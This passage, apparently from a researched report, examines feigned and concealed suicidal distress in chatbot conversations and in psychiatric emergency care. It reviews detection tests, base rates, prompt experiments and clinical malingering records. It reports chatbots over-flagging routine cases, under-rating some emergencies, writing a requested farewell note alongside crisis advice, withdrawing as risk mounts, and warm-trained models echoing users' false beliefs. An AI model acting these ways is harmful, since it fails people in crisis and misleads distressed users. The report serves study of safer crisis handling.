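| Honest, not warned | 19.0 | 4.7 | 27% |
| Feigning, warned of checks | 14.9 | 2.3 | 18% |
| Feigning, not warned | 9.1 | 2.4 | 28% |

Without the warning, the share of checkable details was almost the same for honest people and feigners. With it, honest people more than doubled the number of checkable details they gave. Feigners wrote longer emails but added no checkable details, so their share fell. (The paper's text describes their share as having risen, but its averages show a fall.)

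The warning comes close to meeting Spence's condition for a useful signal, because honest people can provide what it requires more easily than people feigning distress. Honest people still have to do some extra writing, which is less of a burden than most ordeals but may be too much for someone in acute distress.

The result may not hold when people have something to gain. Participants got no reward for a convincing lie, and nobody checked the details. Once feigners learn that nobody checks, they can invent a checkable detail, such as an appointment, as easily as a symptom, such as a fever. In earlier studies of feigned pain and post-traumatic stress by Boskovic and colleagues, the number of checkable details did not reliably distinguish honest people from feigners. In one of them, feigners who received the warning wrote longer accounts than honest people and filled them with false details.

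Ribatti and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 suits the method because it is a single event with test dates, medicines and known contacts. A suicidal crisis sometimes leaves similar traces, such as a recent hospital visit, but a person who has told nobody else may have no checkable details. Checking such details would also require a chatbot company to look into users' private lives, which would give people who want to keep their illness secret another reason to say nothing.

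These methods are of little use for detecting people who hide distress. The SIRS was designed mainly to catch people who claim too much, though it has a supplementary defensiveness scale that counts how many everyday worries a person denies having. Ribatti and colleagues propose studying whether people who hide an illness also avoid checkable details. In a survey they cite, about as many participants admitted to having concealed a real COVID-19 infection (12%) as to having faked one (14%).

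### What chatbots make of text about distress

Tests of chatbots have instead measured whether a model recognises danger when the user describes it honestly. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 invented cases in March and April 2026. The cases ranged from problems needing only routine care to emergencies needing immediate assessment. A language model turned each case into a message, typically over 500 words long, that contained everything a clinician would need to judge its urgency.

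The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were. In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. They had often detected that the person was getting much worse or could no longer keep themselves safe, but justified the delay with reasons such as the absence of active suicidal intent. They reported high confidence in all 23 answers, so a company couldn't have used that confidence to find the mistakes.

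False alarms were far more common. Of 786 wrong ratings, 763 were too urgent. The chatbots overrated 54% of the routine cases and 80% of those that needed an assessment within a week. Clinicians also found the middle of the scale difficult, and two clinicians agreed on a case only 63% of the time. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate other cases more.

Most of this seems to come from the chatbots' thresholds for urgency. The chatbots ranked cases similarly, and when the researchers adjusted each one's labels to correct for its tendencies, accuracy improved without missing more emergencies. A company could adjust a safety trigger in the same way, though a higher threshold would encourage users to exaggerate.

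Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment didn't test whether chatbots recognise misleading information. Every message was faithful to its case, so none contained a false claim of danger or left out the most important fact. A chatbot that rates every emergency correctly would also give the top rating to a faker who copied an emergency message word for word.

People in real danger are often much less explicit than these messages. Mpathic, which AI developers pay for advice on such conversations, had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. It also tested how models respond to signs of eating disorders, including those that users present as dieting or fitness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six major models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than subtle signs, and that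 their advice tended to get worse in long conversations. Mpathic has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but the nonprofit Transluce found a similar weakness in its simulated conversations.

Transluce also found that replies increasingly combine good and bad responses. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a model may tell users to seek support and still provide the farewell note they asked for. A trigger that counted every mention of a crisis line as a success would miss this failure.

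None of these findings is directly about fakers, but together they suggest that a trigger could detect fakers' explicit claims more reliably than the hints that people in real danger give.

Newer tests control for false alarms but not for lies. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play 100 users, 90 with some level of suicide risk and 10 with none. Another model judges whether the chatbot notices the risk, asks about it and guides the user to human help. The 10 users without risk can reveal whether a chatbot detects risk where there is none, but they don't pretend to be in danger. If a simulated user shows signs of risk and then denies having suicidal thoughts, the judge can treat guidance to human help as not relevant. That is reasonable if the denial is true, but a person hiding suicidal thoughts would also deny them.

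### Why a good test can reject more real cases than fakes

The base rate also matters for tests of feigning. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* makes this point about tests of whether patients are really trying during a cognitive assessment.

Suppose that 1,500 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 users are in crisis, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate, and that 0.1% of the rest fake a crisis. A trigger that fires for 90% of both groups flags 1,350 people in crisis and about 899 fakers, so 40% of the flagged users are faking. The company then gives every flagged user a test for feigning with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The test removes about 719 fakers and wrongly rejects 135 people in crisis.

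If only 0.01% of the other users fake a crisis, the trigger flags about 90 fakers. The test removes about 72 of them but still rejects 135 people in crisis, because that number depends only on how many people in crisis take it. Nearly two-thirds of the people it rejects are in crisis. With these error rates, the test rejects more people in crisis than fakers whenever there are fewer than about 188 fakers among the million users.

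The same calculation works with accuracy figures from the experiments. The last row assumes that a human judge is right 62% of the time about both liars and honest people.

| Test (sensitivity, specificity) | Fakers removed if 0.1% fake | Fakers removed if 0.01% fake | People in crisis rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above (80%, 90%) | 719 | 72 | 135 |
| M-FAST, pooled studies (83%, 85%) | 746 | 75 | 203 |
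| SIMS, score above 14 (93%, 28%) | 836 | 84 | 972 |
| SIMS, score above 44 (60%, 98%) | 539 | 54 | 27 |
| SIRS, prison mental health unit (50%, 60%) | 449 | 45 | 540 |
| Human judge (62%, 62%) | 557 | 56 | 513 |

These figures probably overstate how well the tests would work, because the tests rely on long lists of questions that few people in a crisis would answer for a chatbot. The example also assumes that the trigger detects real and faked crises equally well. If it detects 95% of fakers but only 70% of people in crisis, because people in crisis are less explicit, it flags about 949 fakers and 1,050 people in crisis. Almost half of the people flagged are then faking, and the trigger has missed 450 people in crisis before anyone takes a feigning test.

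Treating a wrongful rejection and a served faker as equally harmful makes rejection look better than it is. If turning away a person in crisis does 99 times as much harm as serving a faker, the 135 wrongful rejections in the example do as much harm as serving 13,365 fakers. The test would have to remove more fakers than that to prevent more harm than it causes. For that to happen, about 18,600 of the million users would have to be faking, or 12 times as many as are in crisis.

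## Experiments: whether claiming high stakes gets better answers

How many people fake a crisis depends partly on what they gain by it. They might get a better answer from the same model, or the service might switch them to a better model. Researchers have mostly tested the first possibility. In general, emotional claims do little to improve answers, but a plain request for good work can help.

### Emotional prompts

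The idea that emotional language improves answers became popular in 2023. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote 11 sentences to add to the end of a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career", and tested them on 45 tasks with six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction, a set of fairly simple tasks, and 115% on BIG-Bench, a harder set.

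The average scores show much smaller gains. On Instruction Induction without worked examples, the models averaged 51.65% with plain prompts and 51.98% with an emotional sentence added. Three of the six models, including GPT-4, did worse. With five worked examples, the average gain was about 2 points. On BIG-Bench, where guessing scores 0 and a human expert scores 100, the average rose from 10.16 to 10.61. The gains were larger when Li and colleagues picked the best of the 11 sentences for each task, but a user doesn't know in advance which sentence will work best.

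Later tests also found small or inconsistent effects. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that being polite to a model sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and which was hard to predict. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), encouraging the model produced the largest average change in accuracy, about 2%. Expressing insecurity, the closest of the four tested emotions to distress, had almost no effect.

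*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test most relevant to faking, because its prompts describe the user's own feelings. The researchers put a short sentence expressing one of six emotions, including fear and sadness, before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On school mathematics problems, fear and sadness changed four models' scores by between −1.3 and +0.5 percentage points. On medical questions, changing "I am sad" to "I am extremely sad" made little further difference, and accuracy tended to fall slightly. The effects varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion helped consistently.

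Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion every time. Ordinary users have no such program, and wouldn't know whether fear or joy would work better for a particular question.

These benchmarks use single-message questions with right answers, so their results don't rule out a larger effect on a cover letter or a long conversation. In the 2023 study, 106 people judged GPT-4's open-ended answers, and emotional prompts raised the ratings by 10.9% on average.

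### Threats and urgency

Some users threaten the model instead. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) tested prefixes such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you" on 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and ran each version ten times.

| Model | Correct, no prefix | Correct, flattery | Correct, threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
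| GPT-5 nano | 82.4% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Threats lowered accuracy in three models and raised it slightly in one. GPT-5 nano's accuracy fell by 11 points. In 2025, the same researchers had reported that GPT-4o scored 84.8% on 50 questions with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. When they ran those questions again in February 2026, the gap shrank to 0.4 points, with scores of 82.6% and 82.2%.

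These are threats against the model. Dobariya and Kumar did not test the example from the forum thread about escalation, in which a user threatens to harm himself if the answer is bad.

Claiming urgency can even get a user a shorter answer. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), nearly all models wrote less when the prompt expressed time pressure. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model shortened its answers by 6% to 10%, with almost no change in accuracy. Short answers suit someone in a real emergency, but someone who fakes urgency to get a thorough essay may get a less detailed one.

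### Asking for more effort

Asking for good work produced the largest improvement in these experiments. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Three other language models then compared pairs of texts without being told which prompt had produced each one.

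One test compared two prompts that both promised a winning text would bring funding for a children's hospital. One of them added that the competition was important and that the model had to do well. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the text from that prompt 76.8% of the time. The advantage was greatest for essays (84.0%) and smallest for translations (61.8%).

Changing what was at stake had no such effect. Zhou and Ackerman first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities, and used the choices to rank the outcomes. They then promised the model an outcome from the top or bottom third of its ranking if its text won. The judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Promising to save 1,000 lives did not produce better writing than a competition with no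 stated stakes.

Texts written when the promised outcome was harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated outcome. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar imbalance, in which discouraging prompts reliably reduced effort and performance while encouraging ones had mixed effects.

Length may explain part of the 76.8%. The extra instruction made essays about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. But length is probably not the whole explanation. A separate language model compared the texts on specific qualities, without access to the judges' verdicts. It found deeper arguments in the essays written with the instruction and more concrete recommendations in the failure reports written with it.

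The instruction combined a claim of importance with a demand for effort, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But a user can honestly include both when asking for help with an ordinary cover letter. If that works as well as inventing a crisis, the user gains nothing by lying and may lose something, because the honest request is easier to make.

### When signs of distress make answers worse

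Expressing distress can also worsen a conversation. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, studied OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They recruited 43 therapists and trainees, who played five fictional clients. Each client revealed seven suicide risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, one per message. The therapists checked each of the model's 829 replies for five things clinicians would expect in a good response.

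The model nearly always expressed empathy and suggested seeking support, but it invited the user to keep talking about the problem in only 14% of replies. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on, even though the model named the danger more often. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% in the first exchange to 0.8% in the seventh.

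Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal in response to risk, which users may experience as rejection. But the model might also offer fewer invitations later in any conversation. Every message added a risk factor, and there were no equally long conversations about something harmless for comparison, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. The finding also comes from a single model, comparable to GPT-4o mini on academic benchmarks.

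If the pattern is common, fakers have little reason to keep adding symptoms, and people in real trouble learn that the more they tell the chatbot, the less it will talk with them. That gives them a reason to hide their symptoms.

A warm reply can also be less accurate, which is harder to notice. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained models on replies that a language model had rewritten to sound more caring. They told it to reassure users and validate their feelings without changing any facts. The trained models still made more errors and agreed more readily with users' false beliefs, especially when users expressed sadness.

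Someone who pretends to be sad to get a more careful answer from such a model may therefore get a less accurate one. So may someone who really is sad and asks whether a mix of medicines is safe. A company that responds to distress with a warmer model has to check its accuracy on messages from distressed users, because a test with neutral questions could miss the problem.

### Wording that changed the model

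None of these experiments gave the user a different model, which could be a much larger prize when GPT-5 launched.

In its announcement, OpenAI said that the GPT-5 router considered a user's explicit intent when choosing a model, and gave "think hard about this" as an example. People who write advice on prompting soon recommended similar phrases. Researchers have shown more generally that users can get cost-saving routers to choose the stronger model.

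The phrase "think hard about this" gave users an honest alternative to faking distress. In the earlier example from September 2025, a free user valued an answer from the reasoning model at 10 and lost 1 by faking distress. If the phrase brought up the reasoning model, he got the full 10, while a lie that worked equally well would have left him with 9. OpenAI ended automatic switching for the free and Go plans in December 2025, so the phrase no longer changed models for those users.

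### An experiment that paid people to game an algorithm

Prompt experiments measure how models react to people's words, but not how people change their behaviour when an algorithm rewards them. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight studied that behaviour change among 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Lenders there use records of calls, texts and apps to decide who gets a loan, which gives borrowers a reason to change how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid cash each week.

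In some weeks the app paid for one action, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, which showed how easily people could change each habit. For every US cent offered per action, participants sent about 24 more texts a week, but the number of people they called during working hours rose by only half a person. Actions participants could take themselves were easier to change than incoming calls and texts, which depended on others. Gaming was also easier for some people than for others, about 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile as for someone at the 10th.

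In other weeks the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if an algorithm guessed that the participant had a high income, scored well on an intelligence test or was an active phone user. The researchers randomly assigned one of two rules. The ordinary rule used the habits that had best predicted the trait before anyone had a reason to game it. The other was designed to anticipate gaming, so it also accounted for how easily people could change each habit. Some participants learned only the goal, while others saw the formula and could use sliders to see how much different behaviour would earn.

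For income, the ordinary rule rewarded outgoing calls and deducted 0.4 cents for every text sent. The second rule deducted only 0.1 cents per text, because people could easily change how many texts they sent. Frankel and Kartik recommend this kind of adjustment on theoretical grounds.

Participants who saw the ordinary income formula made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts, as the formula encouraged. Those who knew only that the goal was to look rich made about 7 fewer calls and sent about 14 more texts, which would have reduced their payment. Behaviour varied so much that none of these four changes is statistically reliable, but the pattern suggests that people who wanted to look rich didn't know which behaviour the algorithm rewarded.

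The researchers measured each rule's typical error as the difference between the payment it produced and the one a participant's true characteristics called for.

| Rule, averaged over the three traits | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Designed to anticipate gaming | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. The rule that anticipated gaming, when disclosed, had an error only 8% higher than that of the hidden ordinary rule. On data from before anyone had a reason to game, the rule that anticipated gaming was slightly less accurate than the ordinary rule (an error of $3.75 against $3.70).

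The benefit is real but modest. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income and in intelligence scores, so both rules rested on weak evidence, and their errors were larger than the average payment of about $3. Each disclosed rule was used for fewer than 260 person-weeks.

A company might be able to find out what is easy to game without such an expensive experiment. In the supplement to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), a later version of the paper, Björkegren and colleagues built an income rule from people's answers to hypothetical questions about how they would change their behaviour. Their model predicts that this rule would have an error of $3.64 once disclosed, compared with $3.59 for a rule built from the measured costs and $3.88 for an ordinary rule.

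Chatbot triggers are harder to protect this way. A Kenyan participant had to change a week of calls, while a chatbot user only has to type a sentence, so such a rule would give that sentence very little weight.

### What users expect to gain

Users decide whether to lie about the stakes based on what they expect to gain, and they may never learn whether they were right. Suppose a user rates the effort and discomfort of typing a false sentence at 0.1, and thinks it has a one in five chance of improving the answer by 1. The expected gain of 0.2 outweighs the 0.1, so the user types the sentence even if the true gain is zero. Because answers vary from one attempt to the next, a good answer after a lie can look like evidence that the lie worked.

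Beliefs like this can spread without much evidence, even if nobody has gotten a better answer by acting on them. A social media post suggested that models answer better when users offer a tip, and *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes a test of this idea with offers from $1 to $1,000. In Kenya, by contrast, there was money to gain, but people who had to guess at the rule seem to have missed it.

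Removing the actual reward therefore limits the harm fakers do to a company, but may not stop them from setting off the trigger. The company also has to convince users that an honest request works just as well. It has to do so carefully, because a notice that claims of distress bring no advantage could persuade someone in danger that there is no point in speaking up.

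## Clinical records: feigned suicidality in psychiatric emergency departments

Psychiatric emergency departments are the closest human parallel to a chatbot that gives users a benefit when they set off a safety trigger. Anyone can walk in and say they want to die, and saying so can bring a bed, food and shelter. Staff fear turning away someone who means it. Lying takes more effort there than in a chat window, because the patient may have to wait for hours and then convince a psychiatrist in person, but the reward is larger.

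Jacob Appel, who has worked in several of New York City's psychiatric emergency rooms, describes the incentives in Undark's *The Malingering Pandemic* (2019). American law requires emergency rooms to evaluate everyone who comes in, and the police are reluctant to remove anyone who threatens to harm themselves. A psychiatrist who doubts a patient will often record a vague diagnosis instead of malingering because it gives more legal protection. One of Appel's patients had several hundred earlier admissions around the country and went to live on psychiatric wards every month once he had spent his disability payment. Hospitals can't keep the criteria for admission secret because they are set by law, and another patient recited New York's almost word for word, then took a photocopy of the statute out of his papers.

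Reporting suicidal thoughts doesn't guarantee admission to hospital. In *Suicide risk among adults with mental health emergency department visits*, Olfson, Gao and Xie (2021) analysed 9.6 million emergency visits by adults on Medicaid. Hospitals admitted the patient after 28% of visits for suicidal thoughts, compared with 16% of mental health visits without suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

Madan, Graypel and Felthous (2021), in *Two Cases of Feigned Homicidality*, remark that sixty years ago hardly anyone would have threatened to kill another person just to get into a hospital. An involuntary stay could then last months or years, and fewer people with mental illness were homeless. Someone who needs temporary shelter has more reason to lie if the stay will last only about a week.

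### How often doctors suspect feigning

*Feigned psychiatric symptoms in the emergency room* (Yates, Nordquist and Schultz-Ross, 1996) reports on questionnaires that psychiatrists at an urban general hospital filled in on 227 patients over two months. The psychiatrists strongly or definitely suspected 13% of the patients of feigning symptoms. They thought these patients wanted food and shelter, medication or money, or wanted to avoid jail, work or family duties. They confronted fewer than half of the suspected patients and gave none a primary diagnosis of malingering.

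Rumschik and Appel (2018), in *Malingering in the Psychiatric Emergency Department*, collected similar questionnaires on 405 patients in lower Manhattan over one month. The psychiatrists suspected a third of the patients of malingering to some degree, and 20% strongly or definitely. In the strongly suspected group, they most often thought patients were feigning suicidal thinking (58%), followed by depression (39%). They believed 54% of this group wanted a hospital bed and 35% wanted to stay in the emergency department.

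They admitted only 4% of the strongly suspected patients, or about three people, compared with 48% of other patients, according to Simpson (2018) in *Journal Article Annotations*. Simpson praises the study for covering 94% of eligible patients, but notes that some may have come more than once during the month, which could inflate the share of feigners.

The 4% doesn't measure how often lying works, because patients who lied convincingly are among those the psychiatrists didn't suspect, and nearly half of that group got a bed. The same psychiatrist recorded the suspicion and the decision, so some may have become surer that a patient was lying after deciding to send them home. When suspicion was weaker, psychiatrists tended to keep the patient for observation, which may be enough for someone who wants a night indoors. Among suspected patients, those who seemed to be feigning suicidal thoughts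 were more likely than others to get a bed, perhaps because psychiatrists were unwilling to act on their suspicion when a mistake could be fatal.

The rate was lower in Denmark, where public psychiatric care is free. Doctors and senior medical students in three emergency departments strongly suspected 8% of 362 patients of inventing symptoms. They most often attributed this to a wish for attention, which doesn't count as malingering. They returned questionnaires for only 44% of visits, and may have been more likely to fill one in after seeing a patient they doubted.

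Medical charts also give lower figures. In *Race, health, and socioeconomic disparities associated with malingering in psychiatric patients*, Park, Costello and colleagues (2021) reviewed charts from an urban emergency department and put malingering at 5.6% to 7.1%. Yates and colleagues found that doctors often suspect feigning without recording it, so charts undercount suspected cases. Recorded cases probably rest on better evidence, since those Park and colleagues counted had documented reasons.

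### Patients who admitted feigning

Two studies asked patients themselves whether they had feigned or exaggerated being suicidal, whereas questionnaires and charts record what doctors believed. In *Prevalence of Malingering in Inpatient Suicide Ideators and Attempters* (Rissmiller, Wayslow and colleagues, 1998), four of 40 people in hospital for suicidal thoughts or an attempt indicated anonymously that they had feigned. In *Prevalence of malingering in suicidal psychiatric inpatients* (Rissmiller, 1999), six of another 50 said they had deliberately exaggerated or lied to staff about being suicidal. Together that is 11%, but with only 90 patients the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%.

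All 90 patients had been admitted, so the ten who lied had succeeded, unlike most of the suspects in Manhattan. The rate leaves out anyone who also lied on the anonymous form. *Suicidal and asking for money for food* (2016) reports that the motives the first four gave included getting into a detoxification programme and getting treatment for emotional problems, and that none of their medical records mentioned malingering.

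In the first study, a psychiatrist and a psychologist rated each patient without seeing the anonymous answers. Both suspected all four feigners, but they did no better than chance at identifying the honest patients. If that means each suspected half of the other 36, then 18 of the 22 patients each suspected were telling the truth.

Clinicians rarely get proof of feigning from outside the interview. Madan and colleagues describe a 46-year-old man, Mr. B, who said he heard voices, felt suicidal and wanted to kill his sister. After he left the hospital, staff found some of his belongings with a female patient on the same ward. She admitted that they were a couple. They were homeless, needed somewhere to stay for a week, and had agreed to report the same symptoms. They had hidden their relationship because the hospital had refused to keep them on one ward during an earlier visit. Mr. B also had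 a documented history of schizoaffective disorder, so the confession doesn't show that he was mentally well.

Doctors can be sure that a patient is faking and still be wrong. In 1970, psychiatrists described 12 patients whom doctors had believed to be faking psychosis. When other researchers traced ten of them some 20 years later, all ten met the criteria for a psychotic disorder. Those patients had reported psychosis rather than suicidal thoughts, but a doctor has even less to observe when the only symptom is a wish to die.

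### Deaths and self-harm in the following year

If doctors usually identify feigned suicidality correctly, the patients they diagnose with malingering should rarely die by suicide. Researchers checked this at a psychiatric emergency service by matching 4,710 patient visits to state death records. Doctors had diagnosed malingering at 236 of the visits. None of those patients died by suicide within a year, while 16 of the others did.

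Suicide is rare even among psychiatric emergency patients, so the absence of deaths offers only limited reassurance. The table shows the expected number of deaths among 236 people at three different rates, and the probability of no deaths at each rate. The second and third rates come from Olfson and colleagues' Medicaid records.

| Group that supplies the rate | Suicides per 100,000 in a year | Expected among 236 | Chance of none |
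|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients of the same service | 358 | 0.84 | 43% |
| Medicaid patients with suicidal thoughts | 157 | 0.37 | 69% |
| Black Medicaid patients with suicidal thoughts | 50 | 0.12 | 89% |

If the labelled patients had been as likely to die as everyone else at the service, there would still have been a 43% chance of seeing no deaths. The third row matters because doctors apply the label disproportionately to Black patients, whose recorded suicide rate is lower. Zero deaths among 236 people is consistent with a yearly risk as high as 1.3%, more than three times the rate among the service's other patients. To show with the usual confidence that the risk is below the Medicaid figure of 157, researchers would need to find no suicides among about 1,900 labelled patients.

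Self-harm is more common, so the records contain more evidence about it. Researchers had data on later emergency visits for 2,689 of the 4,710 visits, of which 129 carried the malingering diagnosis. After adjustment for other differences, patients with the diagnosis had 2.52 times the odds of returning for self-harm within a year. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.35 to 4.70), but even its lower end contradicts the idea that the diagnosis identifies people who are safe to ignore.

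Some of that self-harm may have been an attempt to get help. *Suicidal and asking for money for food* describes Mr. L, a 59-year-old man with a developmental disability who swallowed five acetaminophen tablets and went to an emergency room, which didn't admit him. A few days later he took 20, a potentially lethal dose, though he may not have understood the danger. He told doctors that he mainly wanted reliable food and housing. A higher threshold for admission can make people exaggerate more, which for Mr. L meant swallowing more tablets.

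These records leave out people who hide their suicide risk. Austin, Shankar and Dinwiddie (2025), in *Malingering in Inpatient Psychiatric Units*, note that psychiatric patients sometimes underreport symptoms as well. Among emergency patients screened with a standard set of questions about suicide, most of those who later killed themselves had screened negative and received no psychiatric care during the visit. Some may have lied, while others may have become suicidal only afterwards.

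### Threats with a condition attached

Some patients threaten suicide unless they get the decision they want. Lambert and Bonner (1996), in *Characteristics and six-month outcome of patients who use suicide threats*, call such patients contingently suicidal. They applied the term to any patient who said something like "I will kill myself if you do not admit me", or who acknowledged after admission that he had exaggerated to get in. A chatbot user who says he will kill himself if his job application fails is making the same kind of threat.

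In one year, 137 patients came to a Veterans Affairs hospital as suicidal, and 45 of them were contingently suicidal. These 45 were more likely than the rest to be homeless, unmarried, dependent on drugs or alcohol, or in legal trouble. *Seven-Year Outcomes of Patients Evaluated for Suicidality* (Lambert, 2002) followed up on both groups about seven years later.

| Outcome after seven years | Contingent threats (45 patients) | Other suicidal patients (92 patients) |
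|---|---|---|
| Suicides, confirmed or highly suspected | 0 | 10 |
| Deaths from any cause | 2 | 18 |
| Patients who survived a serious attempt | 4 | 17 |

This is better evidence than the one-year result, because enough patients died for a difference to show. If the ten suicides had been spread at random over the 137 patients, all ten would have fallen in the larger group only 1.6% of the time. But three of the ten were suspected rather than confirmed. One of those men had talked about riding his bicycle into traffic and died soon afterwards in a collision that the medical examiner ruled an accident. With only the seven confirmed suicides, the probability rises to 5.7%.

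Lambert also warns that the hospital could not trace everyone who had moved. It learned of deaths mainly through its own records, and homeless men with legal problems are probably the hardest to trace, so the count for the contingent group may be too low. Nearly all the patients were men, with an average age of 44. Even if the result is accurate, it doesn't justify dismissing a contingent threat, because about one in eleven of these patients later injured themselves or overdosed badly enough to need hospital care.

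Lambert suggests treating contingency as a matter of degree and using it as one part of a risk assessment. A trigger could detect the "if" in a conditional threat fairly easily, but users would soon learn to leave it out. The condition is most useful for what it reveals about the person's needs, as when a man says he will kill himself unless he gets a bed.

### Who gets the label

Doctors suspect malingering more often in some groups of patients than in others. Park and colleagues reviewed charts and found that the 57 patients suspected of malingering were more likely than 195 other psychiatric patients to be male, over 45, Black, homeless and frequent visitors. About three-quarters of the suspected patients had a psychiatric diagnosis. They also had much higher odds of antisocial personality disorder, but part of that link arises because doctors who follow the American diagnostic manual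 are supposed to suspect malingering in people with that disorder.

National figures show the same racial gap. In *The diagnosis of malingering in general hospitals in the United States*, Punko, Luccarelli and colleagues (2023) estimated that 45,645 adult hospital stays in 2019 ended with a malingering diagnosis. Black patients accounted for 26.8% of these stays but 14.9% of all stays. By their counts, 0.27% of Black patients' stays ended with the diagnosis, about twice the rate for white patients (0.14%).

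Punko and colleagues suggest that poor patients may feign more often because they have fewer other ways to get shelter or care, and that doctors may be quicker to suspect Black and poor patients. Their records can't distinguish between these explanations, but some details make bias hard to dismiss. Sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain and in the United States mostly affects Black people, was the main diagnosis more than ten times as often in stays labelled as malingering as in other stays. The most common single diagnosis among the labelled patients was sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors confirm with tests. Only 15 of the 45,645 stays had no diagnosis other than malingering.

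A record of feigning can also be associated with worse health. Berlot, Pollak and colleagues (2025) used the electronic records of more than 140,000 people with functional neurological disorder, in which patients have seizures, weakness or other symptoms that they experience as involuntary (*Clinical and demographic associations of recorded feigning in functional neurological disorder*).

| In their records | Malingering recorded (2,607 patients) | No feigning recorded (142,773 patients) |
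|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 9% | 6% |
| Suicide attempt | 12% | 2% |
| Housing or money problems | 39% | 6% |
| Substance use disorder | 83% | 33% |

These are raw comparisons, so drug use and poverty could explain much of the extra mortality. The suicide attempts may have come before or after the label. Sicker people also see more doctors, so more doctors have the chance to call them malingerers. Berlot and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing illnesses that need similar follow-up but differ in stigma. The label was more strongly associated with viral hepatitis than with non-alcoholic fatty liver disease. This suggests that doctors' attitudes play a part, but drug use is a common cause of hepatitis and could explain some of the difference.

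The death rates make the absence of suicides among the 236 emergency patients even less reassuring. A patient whom doctors call a malingerer may be unlikely to die by suicide within a year but still be in serious danger from addiction, untreated illness or living on the street.

The Danish doctors also suspected nearly half of the patients diagnosed with a personality disorder, at least slightly, of inventing suicidal thoughts. *Suicide risk, personality disorder and hospital admission after assessment* covers 71,707 contacts with mobile emergency teams in the Netherlands. Suicidal patients with a personality disorder had a voluntary admission rate of 37%, compared with 46% for other suicidal patients, whatever the level of risk. Doctors may have had good reasons for this difference, such as doubts that a hospital stay would help. But patients with personality disorders do not appear to be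 safer. In Olfson and colleagues' records, the suicide rate after visits for suicidal thoughts was 193 per 100,000 among patients with a recent diagnosis of personality disorder and 157 overall.

A classifier trained on clinicians' judgments of who is feigning would learn these patterns along with whatever the clinicians get right.

### A case in Denver

*Malingering in the Emergency Setting* (Zwick, Sharp and colleagues, 2021) describes a 50-year-old man seen in Denver who said he was hearing voices and had stopped taking his medication. He told the triage nurse that he wasn't suicidal. While waiting for a room, he came back and said he was, and staff took him in for evaluation at once. He then also reported a headache and thoughts of killing someone. A head scan showed nothing unusual. The emergency physician was very worried about him and argued for psychiatric admission.

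The psychiatric team instead concluded that the man was malingering. He answered most questions with "I don't know" and said that he spent his nights in emergency rooms. He described severe voices but showed no visible distress and didn't seem to be listening to anything. He grew hostile during the interview and demanded admission for alcohol withdrawal, though he had no signs of it. His records showed emergency visits almost every day and a discharge from a psychiatric ward one week earlier. He had told another hospital that he was prescribed three drugs, but the state's prescription database had no record of them. Earlier clinicians had also diagnosed malingering.

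The team sent him home with a security escort, and he didn't come back for a month. Zwick and colleagues don't say where he went. He already used several hospitals, so he could easily have gone to another one.

The two assessments differed largely because the psychiatric team had evidence beyond the man's words. Some of that evidence was weak. Zwick and colleagues treat it as suspicious that his voices seemed to come from inside his head, although they cite a survey in which 34% of patients heard only such voices. The visit history and the prescription check were much stronger evidence. A chatbot that sees only one conversation is in the emergency physician's position. A stored history could give it evidence more like the psychiatric team's, but would also pass on any earlier mistake about the person.

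### Finding out what the person needs

Zwick and colleagues favour an *adaptational* view of malingering, in which people feign because they are under great stress and judge that a false symptom is their best chance of getting something they need. On this view, the need is usually real. Park and colleagues' charts support this, because the gain that labelled patients most often sought was care for an unmet clinical need. Many were apparently using a false or exaggerated complaint to get treatment for a genuine one.

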